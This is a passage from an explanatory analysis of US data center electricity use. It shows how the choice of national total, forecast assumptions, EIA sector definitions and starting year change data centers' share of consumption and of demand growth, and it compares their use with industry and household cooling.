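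Net generation includes electricity lost in delivery, but the 234 TWh that data centers use does not, so dividing one by the other gives only 5.3%. If data centers cause average losses, power plants have to produce about 248 TWh to supply them (234 ÷ 0.944). That is 5.6% of generation, the same as their share of consumption. An estimate of the fuel burned to power data centers should therefore start from 248 TWh, or a little less, since large sites connected directly to high-voltage lines probably cause smaller losses than average.

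Retail sales have the advantage of being reported monthly by sector. The EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) presents them as a proxy for what customers consume, and news stories about rising demand usually rely on them.

Whichever total an analyst picks, it has to stay the same for every year in the comparison. For 2024, the EIA's April 2025 figures put generation at 4,304 TWh and total consumption at 4,097 TWh, and its latest figure for retail sales is 3,975 TWh. With 192 TWh of data center use in 2024 and 234 TWh in 2025, the possible comparisons are:

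| Total used for 2024 | Total used for 2025 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|
| Total consumption | Total consumption | 4.7% to 5.6% |
| Net generation | Net generation | 4.5% to 5.3% |
| Retail sales | Retail sales | 4.8% to 5.8% |
| Net generation | Retail sales | 4.5% to 5.8% |
| Retail sales | Net generation | 4.8% to 5.3% |

The share rises by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points when both percentages use the same definition of the national total. Mixing definitions can give a rise of 0.5 to 1.3 points, and a reader could not detect the mistake from the two percentages alone.

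As with Berkeley Lab's estimates, a comparison between two years should take both totals from the same edition. The EIA first put 2024 retail sales at 3,962 TWh and later raised the figure to 3,975. Sales grew by 83 TWh in 2025 from the revised figure, but using the old one would put the growth at 96 TWh.

### Power that data centers generate themselves

Some data centers run on their own gas turbines or take power directly from a plant next door, either to supplement the grid or because they cannot get a connection soon enough. Suppose a campus draws an average of 300 MW from its own turbines, or 2.6 TWh a year. Berkeley Lab's method includes that use because it counts servers, wherever their power comes from. The EIA's figures for net generation and total consumption also include it, the latter as direct use. Retail sales exclude it because nobody sold the electricity to a final customer.

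Dividing by retail sales therefore counts the campus's electricity in the numerator but not in the total. The effect on the national percentage is small for now, but it is hard to measure because the EIA's tables do not separate data centers from hospitals, universities and other commercial sites that have their own power plants. All commercial-sector plants generated 16 TWh in 2025, the same as in 2024, and in August the EIA forecast 17 TWh for 2026 and 19 TWh for 2027. Natural gas produced only 8.1 TWh of the 2024 output. Even if data centers had owned all the gas plants, those plants would have supplied about 4% of data centers' electricity that year.

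If data centers had generated the whole 16 TWh themselves in 2025, they would have bought 218 TWh from suppliers, or 5.4% of retail sales instead of 5.8%. The real adjustment for plants in this category must be smaller, since much of the 16 TWh belongs to others.

Total on-site supply could exceed the 16 TWh, however, because the EIA sorts power plants into sectors by the industry code that each plant's operator reports. Turbines that a data center company runs for its own use would normally fall in the commercial sector. A plant whose main business is selling power belongs to the electric power sector, even if its only customer is the data center next door, so its output is included in that sector's 4,275 TWh.

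The recent figures for direct use might also miss a sudden increase. In its 2025 *Monthly Energy Review*, the EIA had no 2024 survey result yet, so it assumed that direct use was the same fraction of commercial and industrial plants' output as in 2023, about 89%. The 2025 figures give the same fraction. If a power-sector plant began supplying a neighboring data center without reporting a sale, this method would miss the new use. The EIA would count the electricity as generation but find no matching customer, so it would count it as losses until survey data corrected the estimate.

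Total consumption is still the safer total for data centers with their own power, because the EIA intends it to include direct use.

### A future share needs a forecast total

A projected share depends on forecasts of both data centers' use and total US use. Smith and colleagues project in their main case that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity. They take the national total from a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid. Dividing 649 TWh by 11.8% gives that total, about 5,500 TWh.

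US electricity use would have to grow about 5.6% a year to reach 5,500 TWh from the EIA's 2025 figure of 4,195 TWh. Recent and expected growth is much slower. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year in 2026* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the EIA expected growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027. In the EIA's long-term baseline case, growth averages about 2% a year through 2050.

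Data centers explain only part of the gap. Smith and colleagues calculate that, if NERC's forecast for data centers resembles theirs, NERC's total implies that all other electricity use will grow by 926 TWh, or 24%, between 2024 and 2030. That is more than 3.5% a year, compared with about 1% in 2025.

If the total grew by 2% a year from 2025, it would reach about 4,630 TWh in 2030, and 649 TWh would be 14.0% of it. But data centers would then account for 415 TWh of the country's 437 TWh of growth over those five years, leaving only 22 TWh for all other users. The 2% forecast includes its own, presumably lower, assumption about data centers, so combining it with Berkeley Lab's projection is inconsistent.

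A better method is to forecast everyone else's use and then add the data centers. Other use was 3,961 TWh in 2025 (4,195 minus 234), which gives the following shares for the same 649 TWh:

| Growth in other use, 2025 to 2030 | National total in 2030 | Data centers' share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,610 TWh | 14.1% |
| 1% a year | 4,812 TWh | 13.5% |
| 2% a year | 5,022 TWh | 12.9% |
| NERC's total | About 5,500 TWh | 11.8% |

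The share differs by more than two percentage points between the top and bottom rows, with the same number of servers. A higher share can therefore mean that the rest of the economy is using less electricity than expected. That would make data centers easier for the grid to supply, even though their share is higher.

The same issue affects the ends of the range. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers could use between 521 and 843 TWh in 2030, and they divide both figures by the same 5,500 TWh to get 9.5% and 15.3%. But the high figure is 194 TWh above the main case, so the national total would presumably be 194 TWh higher too. Adjusting the total at both ends narrows the range to between 9.7% and 14.8%.

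Berkeley Lab's percentages for 2024 and 2030 also use different national totals. Its 4.7% for 2024 matches the EIA's total consumption (192 ÷ 4,097), while its 11.8% for 2030 uses NERC's forecast of 5,500 TWh. Grid planners' figures for annual load often include line losses. If NERC's does, only about 5,190 TWh of that forecast would be consumption, and the 2030 share comparable to 4.7% would be 12.5%. Some of the apparent growth in electricity use outside data centers would then be line losses, which the 2024 total leaves out.

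Even short-range forecasts of the total change quickly. The EIA's August 2026 figures implied growth of 2.9% in 2027, and two months later its forecast was 1.6%.

### Checking a quoted percentage

Four questions are enough to tell whether two quoted shares are comparable:

- **Which year is it for?** A single year, from 2024 to 2025, raised data centers' share by almost a full percentage point.
- **What does the data center figure include?** It may cover every server room or only hyperscale sites, and it may or may not include cryptocurrency mining and power generated on site.
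- **What is the total?** If the author does not name it, dividing the terawatt-hours by the percentage usually reveals it. Guidi and colleagues' 82 TWh and 1.8% imply a total of at least 4,400 TWh, which is too high for consumption and probably means that they used generation. Their figure would be 2.0% of consumption. When an article gives only a percentage, the missing total leaves a wide gap: 5.9% could mean 239 TWh of retail sales, 248 TWh of consumption or 261 TWh of generation.
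- **Is it an estimate of the past or a forecast?** For a past year, the EIA's total is fairly solid and most of the uncertainty is in the data center figure. For a future year, both numbers are forecasts, and they should come from the same set of assumptions.

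## Comparing data centers with industry and other sectors

To put data centers' 5% to 6% share of US electricity use in proportion, people usually compare it with industry's use. Utilities and other suppliers sold about 1,050 TWh to industrial customers in 2025, and Berkeley Lab estimates that data centers used 234 TWh, a little over a fifth as much. However, this compares one activity with an official category that ranges from irrigation pumps to steel mills, and data centers themselves belong to the commercial category.

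### How utilities classify a data center

The EIA's sector figures come from the companies that sell the power. According to EIA's *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026), about 1,735 larger companies file Form EIA-861 every year, about 1,700 small ones file a short version, and a sample of about 650 file Form EIA-861M every month. On the full forms, each company adds up its sales to residential, commercial, industrial and transportation customers, with no separate column for data centers.

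The EIA's instructions include a table of examples to help companies sort their customers. The 2026 instructions for the monthly form list "crypto mining and data centers" as commercial, along with hotels, restaurants, shops, schools, street lighting and chargers for vehicle fleets. The industrial examples are manufacturing, construction, mining, irrigation, fishing and forestry, where "mining" means extracting materials such as coal from the ground. The annual form's instructions, which are valid until July 2029, use the same wording about data centers.

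The wording is new. The EIA's 2022 instructions for the monthly and annual forms gave nearly the same examples but did not mention data centers or cryptocurrency in any sector. A utility that followed those instructions closely would still have classified data centers as commercial, because the EIA described that sector as non-manufacturing businesses. But a utility that sorted its customers by size, as the EIA allows, could have counted a very large data center as industrial. The forms do not show how often this happened.

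The EIA did not draw attention to the change. In its August 2025 notice, the EIA (2025) proposed dropping a survey of solar panel shipments and widening the coverage of its power plant forms. Its March 2026 statement added questions about reserves and clearer wording about outages. Neither summary of changes mentions data centers.

Moving data centers from the industrial to the commercial category could mislead anyone who reads the 2026 figures as a trend. If utilities had been reporting 5% of data center use, about 12 TWh, as industrial and all of them moved it to commercial this year, commercial sales would rise by 0.8% and industrial sales would fall by 1.1%. According to Enerdata, the EIA's October forecast has industrial use growing by 1.2% in 2026, so this shift would hide nearly all of that growth.

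Small utilities are a separate problem because they file a short form that gives only total sales, with no split by type of customer. According to the American Public Power Association's *2024 Average Revenue per Kilowatt Hour Report*, nearly three-quarters of public power utilities and nearly 300 rural cooperatives file this form. The EIA has them fill in the long form once every eight years and uses the answers to estimate the data missing from the short form. If a cooperative has gained a data center since its last long form, the EIA's estimate may assign part of that load to households or farms. These utilities are small, so the effect on national figures is probably slight.

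### Sales by sector, 2025 to 2027

The EIA's November 2026 outlook has the newest forecast by sector. *AI數據中心需求飆升 美國電力消費估2027年再創新高* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the EIA's forecast of 2026 sales by sector and its totals for 2025 to 2027. The EIA now puts total consumption in 2025 at 4,216 TWh, up from the 4,195 TWh it published earlier in 2026. The revision is too small to change data centers' share, which is still 5.6%.

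The 2025 sector figures come from the EIA's 2026 forecast and the growth rates that Enerdata reports. The EIA expected commercial use to grow by 3.7% to 1,557 TWh in 2026, which puts 2025 use at about 1,500 TWh (1,557 ÷ 1.037). The same calculation gives about 1,050 TWh for industry. Households account for what is left of the total after commercial, industrial and direct use and about 7 TWh for transportation. For 2027, the forecast growth rates are 2.8% for commercial use and 2.7% for industrial use.

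| TWh | 2025, as estimated in December 2025 | 2025, worked back from autumn 2026 figures | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential sales | 1,516 | About 1,520 | 1,546 | About 1,540 |
| Commercial sales, including data centers | 1,486 | About 1,500 | 1,557 | About 1,600 |
| Industrial sales | 1,055 | About 1,050 | 1,061 | About 1,090 |
| Total consumption, including direct use | 4,199 | 4,216 | 4,306 | 4,370 |

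The December column comes from Reuters' *US power use to reach record highs in 2025 and 2026* (2025). The two sets of 2025 figures are within about 1% of each other, which is close enough for any comparison with data centers because data center use is much less certain. The last digits in the worked-back column are not reliable because it combines an October growth rate with a November level.

Commercial electricity sales should pass residential sales in 2026, for the first time since the EIA began collecting the data. The EIA has changed the forecast date several times. Its April 2025 figures still had residential sales 31 TWh ahead in 2026. The American Public Power Association reported on another edition, in which the EIA expected commercial sales to move ahead that year. In May 2026 the EIA expected this to happen in 2027, according to Facilities Dive, and in June it returned to 2026,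 according to Reuters (2026). The November forecast has commercial sales ahead by only 11 TWh, or less than 1%.

The commercial sector's expected lead over households in 2026 is small enough that the weather could erase it. In June, the EIA forecast that households would buy 1,512 TWh in 2026. By November, after a hot summer, the forecast was 1,546 TWh, an increase three times the size of the expected lead. The EIA expects a milder summer in 2027 to reduce household use while commercial and industrial use keep rising, so commercial use looks more likely to exceed household use in 2027 than in 2026.

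In the EIA's April 2025 figures, commercial customers already bought more electricity than households in two quarters of 2024, the second (350 TWh against 342) and the fourth (346 against 332). Households still led for the year because they bought more in winter and especially in the summer quarter, when they bought 454 TWh against 403.

Commercial electricity sales are close to residential sales only because they include the 234 TWh bought by data centers. The rest of the commercial sector bought about 1,270 TWh in 2025, about 250 TWh less than households.

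Growth rates from different editions of the outlook can be misleading because the editions may start from different baselines. The EIA expected commercial sales to grow by 5.3% in 2027 in its May forecast and by 2.8% in its October forecast, but both forecasts reach roughly 1,600 TWh that year. The October forecast starts from a higher 2026 figure, 1,557 TWh compared with about 1,530 TWh in May.

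### Data centers against the whole of industry

Retail sales leave out the power that factories generate for themselves. Direct use, which includes this power, totaled 137 TWh in 2025. Commercial sites accounted for about 14 TWh of that, if they consumed the usual 89% of what they generated. The other 123 TWh or so was industrial, and adding it to retail sales raises industry's total to about 1,170 TWh.

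| Data center estimate | Compared with industrial sales | Compared with industrial sales plus direct use |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, 2025: 234 TWh | 22% | 20% |
| IEA, 2025: 224 TWh | 21% | 19% |
| Smith and colleagues, 2024: 192 TWh | 18% | 17% |
| IEA, 2024: 183 TWh | 18% | 16% |

The right-hand column gives the fairer comparison, since the data center estimates also include on-site power. Adding direct use lowers the ratio by one or two percentage points, while going from 2024 to 2025 raises it by three or four. In 2025, data centers used about a fifth as much electricity as industry. The ratio is unlikely to stay at that level, because data center use grew by 22% that year and industrial use by 0.7%.

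Data centers use a fifth as much electricity as the industrial sector, but this ratio depends heavily on how the EIA defines its sectors. The industrial sector is large because it combines thousands of activities that have little in common beyond the EIA's grouping. Transportation, another of the four sectors, uses about 7 TWh, so data centers use more than 30 times as much. Neither ratio shows whether data centers use a lot of electricity for a single line of business. Comparing them with other single lines of business is a better test.

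### Single industries and household uses

The EIA's Manufacturing Energy Consumption Survey has figures for individual industries. It covers factories but not the farms, mines and building sites that make up the rest of the industrial sector. In the 2018 survey, chemical plants used the most electricity, very roughly 150 TWh. Primary metals plants, which include steel and aluminum, used a little over 100 TWh, and food plants used around 85 TWh. Paper mills used somewhere between 60 and 100 TWh, depending on whether the figure includes the power they generate themselves. These figures are rounded for ranking the industries, and the survey has the exact numbers needed for published ratios.

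Data centers now use 234 TWh of electricity, more than any of these industries and about 50% more than chemicals. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report estimated that they used about 76 TWh in 2018, less than chemicals, metals or food.

Comparing 2025 data centers with 2018 factories mixes data from different years. Total industrial electricity use changes slowly, so the mismatch matters less than it would for a faster-growing group of customers, but a single industry's use can grow or shrink a good deal in seven years.

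A planned EIA manufacturing survey may allow a closer comparison with data centers, because it could cover 2025, the same year as the newest data center estimates. PolicyRisk's *Agency Information Collection Extension With Changes* describes the survey, which could start in 2026 and would have about 60 questions instead of more than 250, with an estimated 4,500 respondents. The smaller sample will probably make the results for narrow industries less precise.

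Changes in how industries are classified also complicate long historical comparisons. Adler and Battles, both then at the EIA, described how some industries that the survey had covered moved to the agricultural and commercial sectors when US statisticians replaced their old system of industry codes with the current one. Part of any fall in manufacturing's electricity use across that change therefore comes from reclassification.

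US data centers now use almost as much electricity as all the country's home air conditioning, which takes about 250 TWh a year, or roughly a sixth of household electricity.

The sales data give a rough check on the air conditioning figure. Households bought 454 TWh in the summer quarter of 2024, compared with an average of 337 TWh in the quarters on either side. The extra 117 TWh is mostly cooling, but it understates the year's cooling total because people also run air conditioners in May, June and October, and all year in the warmest states.

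Data centers and air conditioning follow very different patterns of electricity use over the year. If data centers' use was steady, they took about 48 TWh in that summer quarter, less than half of the extra household demand. Similar annual totals are therefore a poor guide to how the two compare in July.

### The IEA's comparison with heavy industry

The most quoted comparison is from the IEA, which projected in its 2025 report on energy and AI that by 2030 the United States would use more electricity for data centers than for making aluminum, steel, cement, chemicals and all other energy-intensive goods combined. The projection covers only energy-intensive goods, but some readers take it to mean that data centers will use more electricity than all manufacturing, or even all industry.

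The IEA's claim covers only "energy-intensive" industries, which turn raw materials into basic ones. The IEA usually includes steel, aluminum and other metals, chemicals, cement and similar minerals, and paper in this group. It leaves out car plants, electronics factories, machine shops, most food processing, mines, farms and construction.

The claim narrowly passes a rough check. The IEA projected that data centers' electricity use would rise from 183 TWh in 2024 to around 420 TWh in 2030. The rounded 2018 figures for chemicals, primary metals and paper, plus a few dozen terawatt-hours for cement and glass, add up to between 350 and 400 TWh, depending mostly on whether the power that paper mills generate themselves is counted. If heavy industry's use stays flat, data centers pass it before 2030. If it grows by 2% a year, which is within the range of the EIA's forecasts for industry in the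 next two years, either could be larger in 2030.

Berkeley Lab's higher projections put US data centers' electricity use in 2030 at 521 TWh in the low case and 649 TWh in the main case. Even the low case is well above any plausible figure for heavy industry, but the main case is only a little more than half of what the whole industrial sector uses today.

The IEA estimates that US data centers used 224 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 60% as much as heavy industry. The claim that data centers will use more electricity than industry is wrong unless it specifies both 2030 and energy-intensive industry.

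### Servers alone

The EIA's long-term outlook estimates that data center servers alone accounted for 7% of the commercial sector's electricity use in 2025, or about 105 TWh. Whole data centers used about 15% of the sector's electricity, by the IEA's and Berkeley Lab's estimates, so the 7% figure is only about half their estimated share. It is also different from the 7% of national electricity use that The Deep Dive attributed to the IEA, since 105 TWh is only 2.5% of the national total.

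Most of the difference is equipment that the EIA counts in other categories. Its model includes data center cooling and ventilation in the general cooling and ventilation categories, which also cover offices and shops. The EIA assumes that data center floor space needs up to 2.9 times as much energy for cooling as other floor space. It projects that cooling will use 84 TWh more in 2050 in its high-demand case than in its baseline. Both cases assume the same weather and population, so the whole increase is due to data centers.

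The rest of the gap is a real disagreement. By the IEA's typical breakdown, servers use around 60% of a data center's electricity. That share of Berkeley Lab's 234 TWh is about 140 TWh, a third more than the EIA's figure for servers. Rounding can't explain the difference, because the EIA's rounded 7% corresponds to between about 98 and 113 TWh. The higher number is the better guide for 2025, because Berkeley Lab has put far more work into counting the machines and the EIA only began to report servers separately from other commercial computing in its 2026 outlook.

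Analysts can also undercount servers' electricity use because the EIA's model spreads it across building types. The model puts standalone data centers in a category called "other buildings" and counts server rooms in offices, hospitals and so on with the buildings they are in. In the high-demand case for 2050, servers use 818 TWh, of which 581 TWh is in the "other" category. Counting only the servers in that category would miss 29% of the total.

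### Other comparisons that go wrong

The most common mistake is to list data centers as a fifth sector alongside the usual four. For 2025 this gives residential 37%, commercial 37%, industrial 26% and data centers 6%, which add up to 106% because the commercial share already includes data centers. Subtracting them from the commercial share corrects the total.

| Share of 2025 retail sales | TWh | Share |
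|---|---|---|
| Households | About 1,520 | 37% |
| Commercial, without data centers | About 1,270 | 31% |
| Industrial | About 1,050 | 26% |
| Data centers | 234 | 6% |
| Transportation | About 7 | 0.2% |

The subtraction is slightly too large, because data centers generate some of the 234 TWh themselves and utilities may record some of it as industrial, so the rest of the commercial sector buys somewhat more than 1,270 TWh. A server room inside a factory also counts as industrial, since it shares the factory's meter. If the manufacturer moves the same computing to a cloud company, the electricity sales move from the industrial to the commercial sector.

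Mixing years distorts the comparison more than any of this. Dividing Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh for 2030 by industry's 1,050 TWh for 2025 gives 62%, nearly three times the true ratio for 2025. It would match the 2030 ratio only if industry used the same amount of electricity in 2030 as in 2025.

Comparing only electricity use greatly understates how much energy industry uses relative to data centers. Industry uses about five times as much electricity as data centers, but more than 30 times as much energy. Factories burn a great deal of natural gas and oil on site, and chemical plants turn some of both into products, so electricity supplies only about an eighth of the energy the industrial sector uses. The energy comparison is almost no use to a grid planner, however, because gas that a factory burns in its own furnace doesn't use the grid.

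Industry can also switch from fuel to electricity. When a steelmaker replaces a coal-fired furnace with an electric one, industrial electricity use rises even if total energy use falls. That rise is a reason to build power plants either way, but it isn't evidence that industry has become less efficient.

Units are a more basic source of error, especially in translation. The Taiwanese report gives the sector forecasts correctly in trillions of kilowatt-hours, but it prints the national totals in a unit that makes them ten times too small. By those figures, US households would use more than three times as much electricity as the whole country, and data centers' 234 TWh would be 56% of the national total. A quick check that the sectors add up to the total catches this kind of error.

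### What a sector label leaves out

If an electric steel mill and a data center each draw 100 MW for the same 8,000 hours of the year, each uses 0.8 TWh. With average grid losses, power plants have to produce about 0.85 TWh for each. The mill is classified as industrial and the data center as commercial, but they need the same generation and transmission capacity. In practice, their hours and their willingness to shut down when power is short differ, but the sector classification doesn't determine these differences.

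Grid planners mostly ignore the distinction between commercial and industrial facilities. In a letter to the EIA, Senator Warren's office cites the definition of a "large load" used by NERC, the grid reliability organization, which covers both kinds of facilities, including groups of them at a single site.

The commercial sector includes electricity users of very different sizes. According to the EIA, the sector's electricity use per square foot set a record in 2003, at 14.9 kilowatt-hours a year, and will pass that record in 2031 or 2032 as data centers grow. A data center campus averaging 300 MW uses as much electricity in a year as about 176 million square feet of ordinary shops, offices and schools would use at the 2003 rate.

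## Measuring each sector's part in growth

Americans used about as much electricity in 2020 as in 2005, although the population and economy had grown. The EIA's *After more than a decade of little change* (2025) attributes this to more efficient equipment and a shift from manufacturing to services, which tend to use less energy. When factories closed or moved abroad, the national total no longer included their electricity use, and efficiency gains offset much of the demand added by new homes and businesses.

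Electricity use began to rise again after 2020. Retail sales grew from 3,718 TWh that year to 4,058 TWh in 2025, or 1.8% a year, according to the EIA. Some of that was recovery from the pandemic, which cut commercial sales by 73 TWh and industrial sales by 43 TWh in 2020. Sales dipped again in 2023, when households bought 59 TWh less than the year before, and have grown since. In a January press release, the EIA (2026) forecast continued growth through 2027, which would be the first four-year run of rising demand since 2007 and the strongest since 2000. It named large computing centers as the main cause.

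Growth of about 2% a year is fast only compared with the past two decades. In February 2025, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* found no evidence of explosive growth nationally, though demand had risen in some states. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey described a similar pattern in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association* (2026).

### Growth by sector since 2023

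| Change in retail sales from a year earlier | 2024 | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | +33 TWh (2.3%) | +32 TWh (2.2%) | +10 TWh (1.0%) |
| Commercial, including data centers | +43 TWh (3.0%) | +43 TWh (2.9%) | +39 TWh (3.9%) |
| Industrial | +25 TWh (2.5%) | +8 TWh (0.7%) | +6 TWh (0.9%) |
| All sectors | +101 TWh (2.6%) | +83 TWh (2.1%) | +55 TWh (2.0%) |
| Commercial share of the growth | 42% | 51% | 71% |

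The 2026 column combines two EIA releases and could be off by a couple of terawatt-hours, because the agency seems to have revised its August 2025 figures between them.

Commercial electricity use has grown the most steadily of the three sectors. Its share of total growth rose in 2025 because industrial growth dropped by two-thirds, while commercial growth was the same as the year before.

The commercial sector's share of growth in 2026 depends heavily on the last month counted. From January to June, commercial and total sales each rose by 23.7 TWh from a year earlier, so the commercial sector accounted for all the net growth. Households bought 4 TWh less than in the first half of 2025, and industry bought 4 TWh more. July and August were hot, and households bought about 14 TWh more than in the same months of 2025. With those months included, the commercial share fell to 71%.

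### How 5% of use becomes half of growth

A group's share of growth depends on its size and on how fast it grows relative to everyone together:

Share of growth = share of use at the start × (group's growth rate ÷ total growth rate)

Data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, equal to 4.83% of retail sales. By Berkeley Lab's estimates, their use grew 22% in 2025, while total sales grew 2.1%, so data centers grew about 10.5 times as fast. Multiplying 4.83% by 10.5 gives their share of the growth in total sales, 51%. Dividing the 42 TWh that data centers added by the 83 TWh rise in total sales gives the same answer.

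The formula also explains why data centers' share of growth is so much lower worldwide. They used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and their use then grew about six times as fast as the total, so they accounted for roughly 9% of growth. In the United States, Berkeley Lab's estimates imply that data centers' use rose by about 24 TWh in 2024, or 24% of that year's growth. Their share roughly doubled to 51% in 2025 because they added more than the year before and everyone else added less.

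The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* also attributes around 50% of that year's growth in US electricity use to data centers. This only partly confirms the Berkeley Lab calculation, because the IEA uses a broadly similar method.

The IEA attributes the rest of the US growth to homes, industry and transport, and does not mention other commercial buildings. The EIA's sales figures are consistent with this. Commercial sales rose by 42.5 TWh in 2025 and data centers' use rose by 42 TWh, which leaves 0.5 TWh for all offices, shops, schools and hospitals. Some of those customers must have used more electricity and others less. The 0.5 TWh is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the data center estimate.

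The IEA also reports that buildings (homes and commercial premises) accounted for more than 70% of the growth in US electricity use in both 2024 and 2025. That share already includes the 50% from data centers, so the two can't be added together.

The same comparison raises a doubt about 2026. Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab project that data centers' use will grow by 68 TWh (29%) that year, to about 302 TWh. The EIA's autumn forecast is that the whole commercial sector's use will grow by about 57 TWh. For both to be right, use in the rest of the commercial sector would have to fall by 11 TWh, or data centers would have to get that much more power from their own generators or under industrial accounts. Berkeley Lab's projection may also be too high.

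### Why the share moves so easily

A share of growth divides one small difference by another, so modest errors in the underlying figures have large effects. If Berkeley Lab's figure for 2025 were 10 TWh too high, an error of about 4%, data centers' true share of that year's growth would be 39%. If it were 10 TWh too low, the share would be 63%. The way an analyst measures total growth matters about as much:

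| How total growth in 2025 is measured | Data centers' increase | Total increase | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales, latest figures | 42 TWh | 83 TWh | 51% |
| Retail sales, with the EIA's first figure for 2024 | 42 TWh | 96 TWh | 44% |
| Retail sales, adjusted for the leap year | 42.5 TWh | 93.5 TWh | 45% |
| Net generation, with losses added to data centers' use | 44 TWh | 116 TWh | 38% |
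| Retail sales, without households' extra use in January and February | 42 TWh | 61 TWh | 69% |

The leap-year row corrects for the extra day in 2024, on which the country used about 11 TWh. Without the correction, growth looks too large in 2024 and too small in 2025. The generation row uses the EIA's November figures, which show output rising from 4,309 to 4,425 TWh.

The last row removes one effect of the weather, the cold start to 2025. Households bought 22 TWh more in January and February than in the same months of 2024, more than two-thirds of their increase for the whole year. The IEA reports that the United States had about 10% more heating degree days in 2025. This measure adds up how far each day's temperature falls below a set level. If household sales in those two months had matched 2024, data centers would have accounted for 69% of growth with no change in their own electricity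 use.

Summer weather can distort comparisons in the same way. August 2025 had 9.1% fewer cooling days than August 2024, and electricity sales fell by 0.5%, according to Utility Dive (2025). August 2026 was hot in most of the country, and the EIA reports that sales rose 4.6% from a year earlier, with households up 7.9%, commercial customers up 5.1% and industry down 1.5%. Comparing only August 2025 and August 2026 would make demand appear to be growing at more than twice its usual pace, whereas sales rose about 2.3% a year from August 2024. Offices and shops also use more air conditioning in hot weather, so data centers account for only part of the 5.1% commercial increase.

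#### The starting year

Starting from a low year makes growth look faster, and starting from a high one makes it look slower. The effect on each sector's share is harder to guess:

| Starting year | Growth in sales to 2025 | Growth per year | Commercial share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 199 TWh | 0.7% | 56% |
| 2019 | 247 TWh | 1.1% | 54% |
| 2020 | 340 TWh | 1.8% | 61% |
| 2022 | 131 TWh | 1.1% | 78% |
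| 2023 | 184 TWh | 2.3% | 46% |
| 2024 | 83 TWh | 2.1% | 51% |

The commercial sector's share of growth in electricity sales is 78% when measured from 2022 but 46% when measured from 2023, mostly because households used much less electricity in 2023 than in 2022. Sales to households barely grew from 2022, but they grew by 65 TWh from 2023.

Data centers' share of growth varies even more with the starting year. Berkeley Lab's estimates imply that they accounted for 36% of the growth in electricity sales from 2023 to 2025, but 51% from 2024 to 2025. Measured from 2018, when they used about 76 TWh according to the lab's earlier report, their share is about 79%. Data centers' electricity use grew more over those seven years than sales to the entire commercial sector did, so the rest of the sector must have bought less in 2025 than in 2018.

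The EIA has published two growth rates for the early 2020s that appear to conflict. One article gives 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2026, including forecast years, while *We expect rapid electricity demand growth in Texas and the mid-Atlantic* (2025) gives an average of 0.8% a year between 2020 and 2024. Sales in 2024 were 6.9% higher than in 2020, or 1.7% a year. Measured from 2019, growth was about 0.8% a year, so the lower figure probably includes the pandemic drop in 2020.

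#### Net and gross growth

Gross growth counts only the increases in electricity use, and net growth subtracts the decreases. A sector's share of net growth can exceed 100% when some customers use less than before.

The EIA's *Commercial electricity demand grew fastest in states with rapid computing facility growth* (2024) gives an extreme example. Between 2019 and 2023, commercial sales rose by 42 TWh in the ten states where they grew fastest and fell by 28 TWh in the other forty, a net increase of 14 TWh. The ten states' increase was therefore 300% of net growth (42 ÷ 14), and the other forty's decline was minus 200%. Virginia added 14 TWh, which was 100% of the country's net growth but a third of the ten states' increase.

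These percentages are correct, but they reflect the small net increase more than Virginia's growth. They are also out of date. In its final figures, the EIA raised 2023 commercial sales by about 2%, which more than tripled the increase since 2019, to 47 TWh. If the ten states' 42 TWh had stayed the same, their share would have fallen from 300% to 89%.

The same thing can happen with national figures. In the first half of 2026, the commercial sector supplied 100% of net growth but 85% of gross growth, because households' use fell. From 2016 to 2020, total sales fell by 45 TWh while households' purchases rose by 54 TWh, so households' share of growth works out to minus 120%. When some groups' use is falling, a writer should give each group's change in terawatt-hours instead of percentages.

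### Berkeley Lab's 33% for 2024 to 2030

Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers will account for 33% of the growth in US electricity use from 2024 to 2030. In their main case, data centers' use rises by 457 TWh, from 192 to 649 TWh. NERC's forecast implies that all other users add 926 TWh, bringing total growth to 1,383 TWh.

The 926 TWh is the weak point, since it assumes much faster growth than in 2025. The share changes a great deal if other use grows more slowly:

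| Growth in all other use, 2024 to 2030 | Other use adds | Data centers' share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| As NERC's forecast implies | 926 TWh | 33% |
| Half as much | 463 TWh | 50% |
| 1% a year, close to the 2025 rate | 240 TWh | 66% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

Every row uses the same figure for data centers. If we instead keep NERC's growth for all other users and vary the data center figure, data centers' share of growth is 26% with Berkeley Lab's lowest projection for 2030 and 41% with its highest.

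The IEA forecasts that data centers will account for about half of the growth in US electricity use from 2025 to 2030, a larger share than Berkeley Lab's 33% but far less electricity. The IEA expects total use to rise by a little over 420 TWh, so data centers would add roughly 210 TWh. In Berkeley Lab's main case, they add 415 TWh over the same period. Berkeley Lab's share is lower because NERC expects much more growth from other users than the IEA does.

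A third figure comes from the photo caption on a news article about Berkeley Lab's projections, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026). According to the caption, which credits only "researchers," data centers will account for more than 40% of demand growth over the next five years.

The shorter period does not explain the difference. In Berkeley Lab's main case, data centers account for 415 TWh of about 1,305 TWh of growth from 2025 to 2030, or 32%. The lab's highest projection would give 41%, but the caption presents its 40% as what researchers expect. The caption also puts data centers' current share at 4.5%, which is closer to the IEA's 2024 estimate than to Berkeley Lab's 4.7%. The caption's numbers therefore probably come from another source, and it would be a mistake to cite the 40% as Berkeley Lab's.

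The headline is also misleading because a sector's share grows more slowly than its electricity use whenever total use is rising. In Berkeley Lab's main case, data centers' share of US electricity use rises to two and a half times its 2024 level, while the amount they use more than triples.

### What else is growing

If data centers accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025, other users accounted for the other 41 TWh. In *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), the IEA expects US use to rise by close to 2% this year, mainly because of data centers, air conditioning and industry.

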